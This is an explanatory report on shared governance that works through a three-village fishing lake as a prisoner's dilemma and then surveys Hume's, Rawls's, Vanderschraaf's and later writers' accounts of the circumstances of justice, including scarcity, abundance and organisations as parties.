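# When shared governance is needed: diversity, scarce resources and mutual gain

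## What problem does shared governance solve?

Shared governance means rules for a common matter that the affected parties make, or live under, together. Villages have used it for pastures and irrigation water, citizens for courts and taxes, and states for fishing grounds and weapons. It is needed when several parties draw on the same limited resource, each acts sensibly for itself, and all end up with less than they could have had.

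### Three villages and a lake

Three villages fish the same lake for one season, and each decides for itself how many boats to send. Every boat makes the fish harder to catch for all the others, so each boat earns 12 coins minus the total number of boats, after costs. Each boat therefore earns 6 coins if the villages send six in total, and nothing if they send twelve.

When each village decides for itself, it sends three boats. The nine boats earn 12 − 9 = 3 each, so each village earns 3 × 3 = 9. No village can earn more by changing only its own number of boats. If the other two send three each, a village that sends two earns 2 × (12 − 8) = 8, and a village that sends four earns 4 × (12 − 10) = 8.

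If each village sends two boats instead, the six boats earn 6 apiece and each village earns 12, for less work. Total earnings from the lake are the number of boats times (12 minus that number), which is highest with six boats, at 6 × 6 = 36. But if two villages keep to two boats and the third sends four, the eight boats earn 4 apiece. The third village then earns 16 and the others earn 8 each, less than the 9 they each earned with no agreement.

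The example illustrates several terms used throughout this report. An *actor* is any party that makes its own decisions. The actors here are villages; elsewhere they will be citizens of one society, users of a shared resource, states, and companies that train AI models. The *baseline* is what each actor would get without an agreement, which here is 9. A *mutual gain* is an outcome that leaves every actor better off than its baseline, as two boats each does. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules that several actors live under, with some way of applying them. A two-boat limit that the villages keep from year to year, with someone to count the boats, would be an example. The lake's fish are a *common-pool resource* because they are hard to fence off and each user's take reduces what remains for the rest.

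The problem arises because each village counts only its own gains and losses when deciding whether to add a boat. If each village has two boats and one village adds a third, the new boat earns 5 coins but takes 1 coin from each of that village's other two boats, so the village gains 3 coins. The new boat also takes 1 coin from each of the neighbours' four boats. The neighbours lose 4 coins, which leaves the villages together 1 coin worse off.

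More villages make the problem worse. If eleven villages each acted alone, each would send one boat, each boat would earn 1 coin, and the lake would yield 11 coins instead of a possible 36. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, found this pattern behind overfishing. He argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in a fishery reflects the fact that, under open access, the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no income left over once the fishers have covered their costs.

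### The choice between two boats and three

A *prisoner's dilemma* is a situation in which each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated. Let sending two boats count as cooperating and sending three as defecting. One village's earnings then depend on the other two like this:

| | Both others send 2 | One sends 2, one sends 3 | Both others send 3 |
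|---|---|---|---|
| **Village sends 2** | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| **Village sends 3** | 15 | 12 | 9 |

The lower row is better than the upper one in every column, so each village sends three. All three villages then end up in the bottom right corner with 9 each, when they could have had 12 each in the top left. This can happen even if nobody is stupid, spiteful or mistaken about the lake.

The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both serve less time if neither confesses than if both do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied the game in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker added the prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. For games with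 more than two players, the same entry uses three conditions due to Per Molander. Everyone's payoff must rise with each additional cooperator, defecting must always give a player a higher payoff than cooperating, and the total over all players must rise each time one of them switches to cooperating. The lake meets all three conditions, since both rows of the table rise from right to left, the lower row always has the higher payoff, and the lake's total goes from 27 to 32 to 35 to 36 as the villages cut back one after another.

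The dilemma is less clear-cut if the villages may send any number of boats. Sending three is then no longer always best, since a village does better to send four when the other two send two each. But the villages are still trapped, because three boats each is the only combination in which any village that changed its number alone would lose.

### Which side to pass on, and who pays for the light

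Some situations need a common rule for a different reason. When two boats meet head-on in the middle of the lake, they pass safely if both turn right or both turn left, and collide if one turns right and the other left. In this kind of *coordination game*, everyone gains by following the same rule, though they may disagree over which one. Two power-driven vessels meeting head-on must each turn to starboard, their own right, under Rule 14 in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), a guide from the American agency that charts coastal waters.

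A rule of this sort needs very little enforcement. Michael Rescorla's *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions as arbitrary solutions to recurring coordination problems. On this account, conventions persist because nobody has a reason to deviate while the others conform. Under the two-boat limit, a village gains more by cheating when the others conform. A third boat is worth 3 extra coins to a village when both neighbours hold back, but only 1 when both send three.

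Villages that want a common rule can still disagree about which one to adopt. If keeping right suits one village's harbour and keeping left suits another's, each will press for its own rule while preferring either rule to none. Game theorists call this a "battle of the sexes", after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. The prisoner's dilemma on the lake includes a disagreement of this kind. If the villages make no payments to one another, two boats each leaves every village better off than the baseline of 9, but so does three boats for one village and two for each of the others, which gives 15, 10 and 10. That makes four agreements worth having (the equal one, and three in which a different village gets the extra boat). The villages will rank these differently, so agreeing to have a limit is easier than agreeing on which village gets the higher one.

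A lighthouse raises another problem. Economists call it a *public good* because one person's use takes nothing from anyone else's and nobody can keep non-payers from using it. Julian Reiss, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, works through a case in which two people each value such a good at 100 and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If one pays for everything, that person loses 50 and the other gets the full 100 for nothing. If neither pays, both get 0. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the good never gets built. This is a prisoner's dilemma too, and John Stuart Mill gave much the same reason in 1848 for having governments build lighthouses with tax money.

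A fourth village on the shore could use the light without leaving less for the others, and could help pay for it, but its boats would take fish that the others could have caught. The villages therefore need to get people to contribute to the lighthouse and to catch fewer fish. Neither label is fixed, however. Reiss points out that whether owners can keep others out depends on technology and on which rights the law enforces, so a lake with patrolled boundaries might stop being a common-pool resource.

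### Changing one condition at a time

The lake needs a common rule only because several things are true of it at once.

Suppose each boat earned 12 no matter how many others sailed. A village with three boats would earn 36 whether its neighbours sent none or fifty, so it would have no reason to care what they did or to bargain with them over it.

Suppose instead that restraint brought no gain. Each of the three villages owns three boats, and the lake yields 27 coins' worth of fish in total however many boats go out, split equally among those boats. The villages still affect one another, since a village that keeps its boats at home loses its share to the others. But each village earns 9 coins whether they all send three boats or all send two, and one village can gain only what the others lose. They may well fight over the lake, but no agreement on the number of boats would make all three better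 off.

The problem at the original lake would also disappear if each village owned only two boats. Each would send both and earn 12 without any rule. The boats would still get in each other's way, but no limit could improve on this baseline. Shared governance would therefore add nothing, even though scarcity and interdependence are both present.

If the three villages on the same lake pooled their earnings and split them equally, two boats each would earn 36 in total, or 12 per village. A village that added a third boat would lower the total to 35 and its own share to about 11.7, so it would have no reason to add one. All three villages would want six boats on the water, and none would mind whose they were. They would only need to coordinate so that exactly six went out. Most groups are not in this position. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls describes a society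 as "a cooperative venture for mutual advantage" that is marked by conflict as well as a shared interest. His account of when questions of justice arise, which builds on David Hume's, starts from that mixture.

### Useful, possible, required

People who argue for common rules often fail to distinguish three claims: that the rules would be useful, that they are possible, and that justice requires them. The lake example shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false.

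Shared governance is *useful* when it offers a mutual gain, as it does for the lake, where every village gets 12 instead of 9. A gain is mutual only if every actor is better off after counting everything they lose, so a rule that helps nearly everyone doesn't quite qualify. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity raises this doubt about the claim that the state makes everyone better off. Some warlords thrive when governments collapse, the Sentinelese islanders seem to get by without a state, and people living under authority give up freedom and self-reliance as well as paying taxes.

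Shared governance is *possible* when the actors could set up the rules and keep them. The arithmetic does not show that the villages could do this, and if anything it suggests they could not, because a village that breaks the two-boat limit while the others keep it can earn 16 coins. Cullity lists three ways out of such a problem. The villages could change what each of them can do, for instance by fencing the lake into parts. They could change what people want, through shame or a sense of fair dealing. Or they could attach a penalty. Breaking the limit gains a village at most 4 coins, so a fine of 5 would be enough if every breach were caught, but if a warden catches only half of them the fine must exceed 8. The warden must also be paid, and each village would prefer that the others do it. The whole agreement is worth 9 coins a season to the three villages together, so a warden who costs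 more than that would leave them poorer than having no agreement.

Numbers matter here as well. Hume observed in the 1730s that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows the other's mind and sees that the project fails if he drops out. A thousand people, Hume thought, could not do it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. (Fishing the same lake season after season changes the calculation again, since villages can then respond to last year's cheating.)

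Whether justice *requires* shared governance depends on what the actors owe one another, which the table of earnings does not show. When there is no agreement and each village sends three boats onto the lake, all are worse off than they need be, yet it is hard to say who has wronged whom. Cullity takes seriously the possibility that people could bring a catastrophe on themselves this way without anyone acting wrongly, though he adds that in real cases those who inherit an emptied resource would have a complaint against those who emptied it. If two villages hold back and the third sends four boats, however, the third is taking a privilege that pays only because the others do not take it, and most people would call that unfair.

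Philosophers disagree about whether this unfairness creates a duty to obey. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that nobody can create an obligation by forcing a benefit on someone. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and then demand that everybody take a turn running it. Rawls adds two conditions to Hart's argument, that the institution must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits voluntarily. Hart's defenders answer Nozick with cases such as a village that needs a fence against tigers, where the benefit is large, the burdens are shared fairly, and there is no way to protect only those who agree to help. The lake seems closer to the fence than to the public address system,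 because the third village sent out extra boats to collect the benefit. Even so, as Cullity notes, showing that someone behaves unreasonably does not show that others may use force against them. Justifying force also requires showing that the good is important enough and that the group has no reasonable prospect of getting it without sanctions.

Rules can also benefit most people and be enforceable, yet be plainly unjust. If two villages bar the third from the lake and send three boats each, the six boats earn 6 apiece. The two villages take home 18 each, and the third gets nothing. The lake still yields its full 36, as it does under the equal limit, so the two arrangements are equally good when judged by the total, and a majority does better under the exclusion. Rawls rejected this way of judging in the opening pages of his book, included in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015). He argues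 that justice does not allow larger gains for the many to outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few, and that the rights it secures are not "subject to political bargaining". On this view, the excluded village has a claim on the other two even if a bargain with it would not make them richer.

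## What conditions did Hume and Rawls set for justice?

Rawls held that the excluded village has a claim of justice on its neighbours, but he thought such claims arise only under certain conditions, which he called the *circumstances of justice*. He took this idea from the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who had worked out the conditions by asking why people have property rules and what would have to change for those rules to become pointless.

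### Why possessions cause trouble

Hume begins *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), by observing that people need food, clothes and shelter but have few natural means of getting them. By contrast, a lion has the strength to feed its large appetite, and an ox, though weaker, wants little and finds its food easily. People make up for their lack of natural means by living together, because a group can join its strength, divide up the work and help members who have bad luck.

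Possessions put this arrangement at risk. Hume argues that nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and that someone who injures another person's body gains no use of it. But possessions are worth as much to a thief as to their owner, and there are never enough of them to satisfy everyone.

Hume traced the rest of the problem to people's limited generosity. He guessed that in nearly everyone the kind feelings together outweigh the selfish ones, and he pointed out that most heads of families spend more on their wives and children than on themselves. But people are generous mainly to relatives and friends, which sets families against each other almost as surely as selfishness would.

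Hume's remedy is a *convention* in which each person leaves the others' possessions alone, on the understanding that the others will do the same. Nobody has to promise anything, just as two men can row a boat together without either having promised to pull his oar. Greed motivates people to follow the convention, since they acquire more in a peaceful society than they could by grabbing. For Hume, property comes after the convention, because before it nothing makes a field one person's rather than another's.

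The convention is worth keeping only if people generally keep it. Hume admits that a single just act can do harm, as when a good man returns a fortune to a miser. He also admits that someone who respects other people's property when they don't respect his may lose by it. A village that sends two boats while the others send three may lose in the same way.

### Hume's limiting cases

Hume tests this explanation in *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), by imagining one circumstance at a time taken to an extreme.

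Hume starts with a world of complete plenty. Nobody there would think of dividing things up, because a person who lost something could pick up another just as good. Hume saw evidence for this in real life, where people leave air and water in common. He adds that in some countries where land is plentiful and water is scarce, people might own water but not land.

Hume next imagines perfect benevolence, with everyone caring as much about other people's interests as about their own. Contracts would be pointless because people would help each other anyway, and neighbours would not need boundary stones between their fields. Families come close to this, and married couples come closest. Religious enthusiasts had often tried to hold all their goods in common, but according to Hume they returned to separate property when their selfishness came back.

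The third case is a society so short of necessities that no amount of thrift and work can keep most of its members alive. Nobody would blame the survivors of a shipwreck for seizing whatever might save them, or expect people starving in a besieged city to die out of respect for property. Hume notes that even in milder emergencies, the authorities open granaries without asking the owners.

Finally, Hume imagines a decent man among ruffians, far from any law. The man must arm himself with any sword or shield he can find, no matter who owns it, because restraint would protect neither him nor anyone else. Hume similarly views war as a suspension of justice between sides that no longer benefit from justice.

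Plenty and benevolence would make property rules useless, since nobody's claims would conflict. Under desperate want or general ruthlessness, claims do conflict, but the rules can no longer bring peace and security. Hume concludes that justice exists because it is useful in the ordinary situation between these extremes. People there favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fairness, and they get little from nature without work but a good deal with it. He adds that beings who could each live entirely alone would have no use for justice, and that people would owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist them. Many readers have found this last claim hard to accept.

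Hume used the same reasoning to decide what the rules should say. He rejected giving the most to the most virtuous because people disagree about merit and overrate their own, so such a rule would not settle disputes. He took equal shares more seriously, and conceded that any departure from equality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich. But he argued that equality would not last, because some people work harder or more skilfully than others. Maintaining it would require constant inspection by officials whose power would soon turn into tyranny, and would make everyone poor by discouraging effort. Hume settled on rules that let people keep what they produce, leave it to their children, trade it by consent and rely on contracts. For him, property rules exist to keep the peace and to make work and trade worthwhile. By that standard, a limit on boats, which anyone on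 the shore can count, is better than a rule that gives the most fish to the most deserving village.

Hume's limiting cases prove less than he wanted. They make it plausible that people stop insisting on property in a shipwreck. But it doesn't follow that the owner's right has lapsed unless usefulness is the sole basis of that right, which is the point in dispute. Someone who believes in natural property rights could say that the survivor infringes the owner's right but has an excellent excuse. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, also disputes the benevolence case, arguing that justice might still apply among people with no moral flaws. Commentators disagree, too, about what Hume's conditions commit him to. Hope (2010) argues, against criticisms by Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, that the conditions do not assume justice is a bargain for mutual advantage.

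### Rawls's list

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes the circumstances of justice as the normal conditions under which human cooperation is "both possible and necessary". He divides them into objective circumstances, which concern people's situation, and subjective circumstances, which concern the people themselves.

The objective circumstances are these:

- Many people live at the same time on one definite territory.
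- Their physical and mental powers are similar enough that no one of them can dominate the rest.
- All of them are vulnerable to attack, and the others can block any one person's plans by joining forces.
- Resources are moderately scarce. There is too little for cooperation to be superfluous, but enough that joint ventures need not fail.

On the subjective side, people's needs are similar or complementary enough that they can gain from cooperating. But each person has a separate plan of life, and these plans lead people to claim the same resources for different purposes. People also know only some of the relevant facts, reason and remember imperfectly, and let anxiety, bias and preoccupation with their own affairs distort their judgment. Rawls attributes some of these failings to selfishness and negligence but regards most of them as a normal part of being human. They lead people to hold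 different religious, philosophical and political beliefs.

"Possible and necessary" means more than "useful". The two-boat limit is useful because every village gains from it. Cooperation is possible only if joint ventures can survive, which they could not in Hume's starving city or among his ruffians. It is necessary if people cannot get its benefits through separate efforts. They need not be in danger of dying without it, since Rawls contrasts "necessary" with "superfluous". The two-boat limit is necessary in this sense because no village can improve on the baseline alone. Whether it is possible depends on whether the villages would keep to it.

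People have a reason to agree because everyone gains from cooperation. But everyone also prefers a larger share to a smaller one, so they need principles for choosing between possible agreements, such as the four that would benefit all three villages. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* explains why moderate scarcity matters. People don't need to ask what a fair share is when resources are plentiful, and they can't answer the question when scarcity is extreme, because equal shares would be too small for anyone and nothing would justify leaving someone out. Rawls compares justice to physical courage, which people would have no occasion to show if they never faced injury or death. The circumstances of justice likewise create the occasion for justice, but they do not show which division would be just.

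### Different ends and the veil of ignorance

Rawls added something essential to Hume's account, although he wrote that he had not. Hume traced conflict to selfishness and limited generosity, while Rawls traced it to people having different ends, which need not be selfish. Rawls says that saints who shared one religion and one clear goal would have no disputes about justice, but saints with different ideals can be as bitterly opposed as anyone else. Suppose one village wants money from the lake to feed its poor, another to build a temple and the third to run a school. Nobody is keeping a coin for themselves, but the lake yields at most 36 coins, and the villages will still disagree about who should have them.

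Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, points out that Hume and Rawls also apply justice to different things. Hume wanted to explain where property rules come from and why people feel bound to obey them, so he treats justice as a virtue of people who follow the rules. Rawls asked when rules can and need to be just, so he treats it as a virtue of the rules themselves. Rawls can therefore condemn a rule that everybody reliably follows. He notes that even a balance of hatred and hostility can be stable if each side expects any change to leave it worse off.

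Rawls uses a thought experiment called the *original position* to work out which rules are just. The parties in it must all agree on the principles that will govern their society's main institutions, choosing from a short list of rival conceptions of justice. They choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, so none of them knows their own class, talents, strength, plan of life or willingness to take risks. Nor do they know how rich or advanced their society is, or which generation they belong to. They do know the general facts of politics, economics and psychology, and that their society is in the circumstances of justice. No such meeting has to take place, since anyone can reason under these restrictions at any time.

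Hume's conditions give the parties something to decide. If the parties believed that goods were unlimited, or that everyone shared one ideal, they would not need principles for dividing anything. Rawls also assumes that the parties are *mutually disinterested*, meaning that none will sacrifice their own ends for the others. He assumes this for the thought experiment and does not claim that people are really like this. Once the veil lifts, the parties may find that they love their neighbours, but Rawls did not want his principles to depend on that.

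The veil makes bargaining pointless. A delegate who does not know which village she speaks for has no reason to demand the extra boat for any particular one. She also has good reason to reject a deal in which two villages bar the third, since hers might be the third. Rawls uses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite to show what happens when the parties do know who they are. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they must divide up the evenings. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, and Luke has the opposite preference. Braithwaite's bargaining analysis gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17, because Matthew has the stronger threat. Rawls replies that a higher tolerance for noise does not entitle anyone to more evenings.

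Some critics doubt that Hume's conditions and Rawls's veil of ignorance are compatible. Martínez de Pisón (2021), in *Rawls y Hume*, asks whether the parties can know that they are creatures with desires and yet ignore this when they debate principles. The objection seems weaker if we distinguish general knowledge from particular knowledge. A delegate can know that three villages are overfishing a lake without knowing whose boats her proposal would limit. However, by including Hume's conditions, Rawls qualifies his claim that his principles always hold. He adds "under the circumstances of justice", so they may not apply to a society outside those circumstances.

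### Vanderschraaf's two conditions

Peter Vanderschraaf argues in *The circumstances of justice* (2006) that the conditions usually credited to Hume are neither sufficient nor necessary for justice to exist between people. They are not sufficient because they can all hold in a prisoner's dilemma or in what Thomas Hobbes called the state of nature, a war of all against all without government. Vanderschraaf says there is no justice between the parties in either case.

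Vanderschraaf uses a shipwreck story, which Tebble retells, to show that justice does not require limited generosity. The survivors are perfectly selfless and have very little food. Each is tempted to leave all of it to the others, but they would all starve if everyone did so, so they agree to divide it. Vanderschraaf concludes that justice needs a moderate conflict of interests, whether or not those interests are selfish.

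His own conditions come from game theory. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices at which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. It is *strict* if any party that did so would lose. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to Vanderschraaf, parties are in the circumstances of justice with respect to each other when both of these hold:

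1. They are in a conflictual coordination game, meaning one in which the parties prefer different outcomes. It has several strict Nash equilibria, and at each of them some parties get less than their greatest payoff.
2. They have common knowledge that each party is rational and does her part in a strict equilibrium that gives no party her greatest payoff.

Vanderschraaf holds that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for what he calls generic norms of justice, which are practices that benefit everyone and require some sacrifice. The conditions seem sufficient because a strict equilibrium gives each party a reason to do its part as long as the others do theirs, and common knowledge lets each count on the others. Nobody gets their greatest payoff, so everybody gives something up. Each element also seems necessary. If there were only one equilibrium, there would be no rival arrangement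 for anyone to give up. If it were not strict, somebody could stop cooperating without losing anything. Without common knowledge, a party that restrained itself might be the only one doing so. If one party got everything it wanted, only the others would be making a sacrifice.

The lake does not meet these conditions if the villages fish it for a single season, because three boats each is then the only strict equilibrium. Yet the lake fits Rawls's list rather well, since the fish are scarce, the villages are evenly matched and their claims conflict. It is therefore a small example of Vanderschraaf's point that the usual conditions are not sufficient.

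Now suppose the villages fish year after year without knowing which season will be the last. If any village breaks the agreed limit, all three go back to three boats for good. A village that sends four boats under the equal limit gains 4 coins that season (16 instead of 12) and loses 3 coins in every later one (9 instead of 12). Cheating therefore loses money if the village expects, on average, more than one and a third further seasons. If the agreement instead gives one village a third boat, each of the other two could gain 2 coins by cheating but would then lose 1 coin a season, so they will keep to it if they expect more than two further seasons.

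With a long enough future, any of the four agreements can hold, and each village prefers the one that gives it 15 coins. This is the conflict over equilibria that condition 1 requires. (The equilibria are strict only if we ignore changes of plan that never affect how many boats sail.) The open-ended future is essential, as *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021), a discussion of Vanderschraaf's work, points out for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the villages may send only two boats or three, and all know that the tenth season is the last. Each will send three in the tenth season, because there is no later season in which the others could respond. Restraint in the ninth then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

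A long future is not enough to meet condition 2. The villages could have four workable agreements to choose from and still adopt none, because each village is waiting for the one that favours it. They meet the condition once they all know that every village is keeping to two boats. Each then earns 12 and gives up the chance of 15. As worded, though, the condition also seems to fit three villages that all know they will each send three boats for ever. That is a strict equilibrium, but it leaves everyone at the baseline.

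Vanderschraaf's later restatement, also called *The Circumstances of Justice*, avoids this problem. It requires that there be several optimal conventions, each reached by everyone contributing to a joint gain, and that each contributor risk being let down by the others. The repeated lake example fits this well, since a village that keeps to two boats loses out if a neighbour sends four. Vanderschraaf considers this version closer to Hume's account than the list that bears Hume's name. Hume did remark that one person's justice may be harmful unless others follow the example, which supports Vanderschraaf's view.

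Rawls can answer the prisoner's dilemma, however, because he said only that people in the circumstances of justice need principles for settling their claims, not that they will behave justly. The villages on the one-season lake still have reason to ask what a fair limit would be and whether to pay a warden to enforce it. A convention could meet Vanderschraaf's conditions while requiring a great deal of one party and almost nothing of another, so the conditions are more useful for working out whether people will keep to a rule than for judging whether the rule is fair.

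### Nations, firms and churches

Rawls's list describes individuals with bodies and plans of life, but the villages on the lake are groups. In an earlier article, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) wrote that "person" could mean a human individual but also "nations, provinces, business firms, churches, teams, and so on". He cared that several parties press claims on one another, although he gave human individuals "a certain logical priority".

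Hume also argued that the boundaries of justice widen from the family to a society, and then to several societies that deal with each other for mutual convenience. He added in the next section of the *Enquiry* that states need justice less than individuals do, and so may break a treaty more readily than a person may break a promise.

In one way, organisations fit Rawls's picture better than people do. Rawls observed that nations and churches often pursue only their own interests when dealing with each other, while their members show intense loyalty and devotion. For example, a council member may refuse to give up one of her village's boats even though she would give her last coin to a hungry neighbour.

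The 1958 article also describes a procedure that real organisations could follow more easily than the veil of ignorance. The parties know who they are, and each proposes principles for judging complaints. The principles they all accept will bind them in future cases they cannot foresee. Rawls says a party would then choose as if its enemy were to assign its place. But the procedure works only if the parties' fortunes might change. A village that is sure of having the largest fleet for the next fifty years can propose that fishing rights be based on fleet size, and it may be strong enough to hold out until the others give in.

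Several items on Rawls's list change when the parties are organisations:

| Condition | Among individuals | Among organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared territory | Neighbours cannot avoid one another | A common market or resource can have the same effect, even at a distance |
| Comparable powers | No one person can dominate the rest | One may be a thousand times larger than another, and they can grow, merge or split |
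| Vulnerability | Others can injure or kill them | Rivals can bankrupt a company or blockade a state |
| Moderate scarcity | Extreme want means death | Extreme want may mean closure, which the members can survive |
| Plans of life | Each person has their own | Owners, members or governments set the aims, and may disagree about them |
| Limited knowledge | Memory and attention fail | Records and specialists help, but rivals keep secrets |
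| Diverse beliefs | People differ in religion and philosophy | Churches differ in this way, but two companies may want exactly the same thing |

The largest difference is in power, which affects whether a weaker party has anything to bargain with. Scarcity also changes, but less obviously. Hume's shipwrecked sailor may take what belongs to others because he would otherwise die. A company close to bankruptcy has a weaker excuse for doing so, since its staff can look for other jobs. States are harder to judge, because the collapse of a state can kill many of its citizens.

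Companies can also have conflicting claims without holding different beliefs. Two firms that both want to sell the most fish will clash because they want the same thing. Rawls's short version of the circumstances of justice, conflicting claims under moderate scarcity, therefore applies to companies more easily than his full list does. Deep disagreement about religion or morality matters more for churches and states, and for the people inside every organisation.

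The priority Rawls gave to individuals matters most when organisations reach an agreement. Under the equal limit, each village earns 12 coins. If one village has four households and another has twelve, that comes to 3 coins per household in the first and 1 in the second. A headman who kept all the money would leave the other villagers with nothing. Some residents would therefore have a complaint even if the villages, as organisations, had none against one another.

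## Would abundance or extreme scarcity remove the need?

Hume and Rawls both included moderate scarcity among the conditions under which justice serves a purpose. If they were right, rules for sharing resources would be unnecessary if there were plenty of everything, and useless if there were far too little. Later writers have challenged both parts of this claim.

### What plenty cannot supply

Hume thought justice would be "an idle ceremonial" if people could replace whatever they lost. But one of his examples shows how hard it is to have plenty of everything at once. Defenders of the freedom of the seas argued that ships do not use up the water they sail on. Hume remarked that nobody would have opposed them if the profits of navigation had been equally inexhaustible. Similarly, the three villages have enough water for sailing but fewer fish than they want.

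The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that some goods can never be plentiful for everyone, however rich a society becomes. He called them *positional goods* but never defined the term neatly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition: they are scarce goods whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some limits on supply are physical, since nobody can paint another Rembrandt or make more natural coastline. Other limits are social, since a status symbol stops working once everyone has one, and a beach can't stay undiscovered once crowds visit it.

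Hirsch called these goods positional because access to them usually depends on how a person ranks against others in something else, such as money or qualifications. If a hundred people with degrees apply for three senior jobs, the jobs go to the three with the best qualifications. If they all study for two more years, there are still only three jobs. Hirsch thought economic growth makes this competition worse, because people who already have enough food, clothing and shelter turn to goods that growth cannot multiply.

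The competition can become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the lake has one sheltered mooring, worth 12 coins, which goes to the village with the grandest boat, or by lot if several are equally grand. Each of the three villages can spend 3 coins on decoration or spend nothing. If nobody decorates, each has a one-in-three chance of the mooring, worth 4 coins on average. A village that decorates alone is certain to get the mooring and gains 9 coins after paying for the decoration. The others therefore decorate too, and each village still has a one-in-three chance, now worth only 1 coin after the cost of decorating. A ban on decoration would save the villages 9 coins between them, though there would still be only one mooring.

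Some critics would tell the villages to want less. *Scarcity* (Claassen, 2009) describes a long ascetic tradition of such advice and reports some anthropologists' view that hunter-gatherers rarely felt scarcity because they wanted little. Economists such as Robert Frank prefer common rules, for instance a tax on consumption, because one person who drops out of a status race loses it. Tyssedal adds that wasteful competition does not depend on envy or status. People may compete for houses by the sea because they like the sea and the shoreline is limited.

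### Disagreement without a shortage

Some conflicts would remain even if nothing were scarce. In a discussion of Rawls that Tebble sets out, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people with unlimited goods would still need rules of justice, because some might be spiteful and because their ideas of a good life might require them to use the same resources differently. Tebble imagines three religious groups whose demands would conflict even in a land of plenty. One must build a particular temple, another must build a different temple and allow no others, and the third forbids temples altogether.

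Rawls had also expected religious and philosophical differences to outlast scarcity, but he kept scarcity on his list. Cohen and Tebble conclude that scarcity does not belong there, because people would need justice without it. This goes too far, because a need can have more than one cause. The temples show that disagreement alone can create a need for justice, but two people who agree about everything may still both want the last loaf of bread. Estlund says more accurately that either competing interests or conflicting beliefs are enough to raise questions of justice, so neither is necessary.

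While Cohen thought conflict would survive the end of scarcity, Michael Sandel thought close ties could remove conflict even where goods are scarce. According to Tebble, Sandel argued that members of a family or a close community share many goals and understand one another well, so they rarely need to appeal to justice. Sandel concluded that justice is the first virtue of institutions only conditionally, as physical courage is in a war zone.

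Tebble collects several replies. Thomas Aquinas observed that people with a common goal may still disagree about how to pursue it. Simon Caney gives the example of a devoted religious community that splits over whether women may hold office. Susan Moller Okin considers a wife whose husband is so generous that she never has to ask for her share of the family's property. She may still need a right to that share, because we can't judge whether the marriage is fair without knowing whether she would be entitled to it if she asked.

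Tebble himself thinks that even complete agreement would not remove the need for rules in a large society. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that nobody can know what millions of strangers need, or which resources would best supply it, because each person holds only a small part of that knowledge. Strangers therefore need rules that let them act on what they know without consulting everyone else. This need seems more like the boats' need for a rule about passing than like a quarrel over fish, because it does not depend on people having opposing claims.

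### People without moral flaws

Estlund asks whether justice would still apply if nobody had any moral failings. He imagines several people who each have a parent dying painfully of a curable disease, but there is only one dose of the medicine. Each desperately wants to save their own parent, which is hardly a vice. Yet their desires conflict, and they face the question of who should get the dose.

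A follower of Hume could answer that people with enough goodwill would settle the matter without any rules. Estlund accepts that this could happen but holds that justice would still apply. He distinguishes the conditions under which people *need* rules of justice from those under which such rules *emerge* and those under which the standard of justice *applies*.

The lake illustrates his argument. At first, the villages keep to two boats each because a warden fines anyone who sends more. Later the fines lapse, but each village keeps to the limit because the others do. Later still, the villagers come to think the limit is right and would keep to it without a warden, whatever their neighbours did. But if sending two boats was just when there was a warden, it is just now, and sending four would be unjust. The villages still want more fish than they take, just as two friends who toss a coin to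 choose a restaurant may still prefer different ones afterwards.

Estlund grants that justice would not apply to people whose aims and beliefs never conflicted. But he thinks that even flawless people might need a government. A good person may not always put justice first. For example, someone who lost a fair draw for medicine might take it anyway for their dying mother. Goodwill also doesn't determine what the rule should be. Many different systems of property could be just, so people may need a law or convention to select one before they can know what justice requires of them.

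### When there is not enough

The single dose of medicine is also a case of extreme scarcity. Hume thought that the rules of property lapse when most people will die whatever they do, but other rules may still hold. He clearly implied that no one would think it criminal for starving people beyond the reach of any law to divide the available bread equally by force, and equal division is itself a rule for sharing.

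Hubin (1989), in *Scarcity and the Demands of Justice*, considers what Rawls's approach would require of a society that cannot give everyone an acceptable minimum, however carefully it uses its resources. He thought "moderate scarcity" a misleading name for the usual assumption and suggested "moderate abundance" instead, because theories of justice normally assume there is enough to meet everybody's minimal needs (quoted in Wienhues, 2021, *The Principles of Distributive Justice*). One principle he considers for harsher conditions is a *scarcity principle*, which arranges inequalities so that as few people as possible fall below the minimum.

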